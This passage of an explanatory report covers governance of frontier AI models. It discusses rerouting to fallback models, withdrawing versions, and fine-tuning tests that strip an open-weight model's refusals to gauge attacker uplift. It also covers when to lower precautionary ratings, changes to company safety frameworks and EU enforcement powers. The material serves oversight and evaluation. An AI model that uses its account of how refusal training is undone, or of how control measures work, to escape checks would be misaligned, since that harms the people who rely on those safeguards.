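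Rerouting to a fallback model works only if that model is clearly weaker. GPT-5.2 Thinking completed fewer simulated attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's tests, but equalled or beat it in all three groups of Irregular's challenges. If Irregular's results are the better guide, rerouting may have reduced the danger very little. A developer should test the fallback model as carefully as the one it replaces.

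A developer can also withdraw a version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Withdrawal stops further use of a closed model, but people keep the software it has already written and what they learned from it. It also disrupts every customer whose product depends on that version. It makes most sense when the danger is serious and narrower restrictions have failed.

### Why open weights leave no second chance

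None of these measures works on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control the copies. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. The decision to publish the weights is therefore the developer's last chance to control the risk.

OpenAI's framework tries to compensate by calling for pre-release tests to include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. As a capable attacker would, the testers remove the model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous skill and add the best available scaffold. They then compare the result with the capability threshold. If this strengthened version stays well below the threshold, the developer has some reason to think outsiders won't easily push the model above it.

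Such a test can only cover the methods and data that the testers have. The margin also has to be wider than for a closed model. A developer of closed models needs a gap large enough to last until the next test and the completion of its safeguards. With open weights, no later safeguard will arrive, so the gap has to last for as long as the copies matter:

gap = r × L + e

In this formula, r is the rate at which outsiders improve the model, L is how long the copies remain useful to an attacker, and e allows for errors in the test. As an invented example, if outsiders add one point a month for two years and the test may underestimate the model by five points, the model should score at least 29 points below the threshold. The period L ends when attackers can easily get something better, not when the developer stops supporting the model. Its length therefore depends on what other companies release,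 which the developer can't control.

### How a rating comes down

Developers should be able to lower a precautionary rating when better evidence arrives. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it wrote that it "may remove or adjust" them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. In that announcement, the company gave no deadline for deciding and named no test that would determine whether the model had passed.

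The decision rule for raising a rating can also be used to lower it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a rating can come down once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold falls below 4.8%. With the invented figures from the earlier biology example, one failed test lowers the probability from 30% to about 9%, and a second lowers it to 2%, so two failures would justify a lower rating.

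But once the developer has paid to build the safeguards, lowering the rating saves only the cost of running them and the inconvenience to users. If that is a quarter of the original cost of a false alarm, a miss becomes 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability has to fall below 1.2% to justify lowering the rating. Two failed tests are no longer enough, though a third would bring it down to about 0.5%. A rating should therefore usually be harder to lower than to raise.

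Evidence like the laboratory trial with novices could lower a biology rating, although that trial was too small to settle the question for Opus 4 alone. By the time such a trial ends, few people have much reason to reopen an older model's rating.

Some protections are worth keeping even if the rating proves too high. For ASL-3, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives security staff far more time to notice. The limit protects against theft for any purpose, and ordinary users never see it. Filters on biology questions are a better candidate for removal because they sometimes block legitimate work.

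Anthropic lowered one published rating in June 2026 when it corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it did so to fix an inconsistency, not because of new evidence about the models.

### When the rule changes instead of the rating

A developer can also change what a rating means or requires. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion. Two months later, it removed the Medium level and the persuasion category. Its later models therefore had no persuasion rating, although nothing had shown that they were less persuasive.

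OpenAI found that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, and also argued that many of the solutions lie with society as a whole. For persuasion, it now relies on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Both reasons are plausible, but the public no longer gets regular measurements in either area. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time for its safety reviews. The timing gave critics grounds for suspicion, though it doesn't show that one caused the other.

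In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to suit more capable models and the settings in which they work. There is a good case for this, because the Hugging Face incident happened during testing and the old rules focused on release. But a company that writes its standard while handling the first model that needs it will be tempted to choose one the model can meet.

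Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

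Critics reply that a promise to pause is valuable only if a company keeps it when pausing hurts its interests. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's argument against pausing is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. The trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about 14 points a year, so a company that stopped for two weeks would fall behind by about half a point. One that stopped for six months would fall behind by seven, more than the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's partial halt in the summer of 2026 shows that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not that it could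 stop for as long as the old policy might have required. Anthropic could have kept a commitment to short pauses and still avoided most of the danger it described.

A legal document may be harder to change than a voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach and may go beyond them. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document depends mostly on OpenAI's willingness to keep it.

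### What regulators can do

Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. The European Union has the strongest powers to provide that help. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

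| Power | What it allows | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demanding documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, with access that can include source code | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Asking a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

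The Commission's power to request measures comes closest to what a raised rating calls for. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there legally binding. A company could then no longer drop a promise to monitor its models or limit access by rewriting its own policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But a recall, like any other action against open weights, would have limited effect because copies would survive on private machines.

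The Commission has moved cautiously. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

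On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, 138 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, whereas Astra had gone from warning to release in 27 days. At that pace, the Commission can change the conditions for keeping a model on the market, but it will rarely influence the decision to release it.

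Limited staff may be one reason for the pace. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. Christoph points to the EU's law on large online platforms as a precedent. The Commission opened cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year, and the platforms still took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

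The law's exemption for research is a harder obstacle. The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters for every future Critical model because containment has to begin during development. If the exemption covers development, the EU can regulate a model only once it is released, which is after the developer first discovers how dangerous it is.

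The US federal government has relied largely on requests and voluntary disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reports one such request, which cited security concerns. In August, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI told the White House about Astra voluntarily, so another company in the same position might have told nobody.
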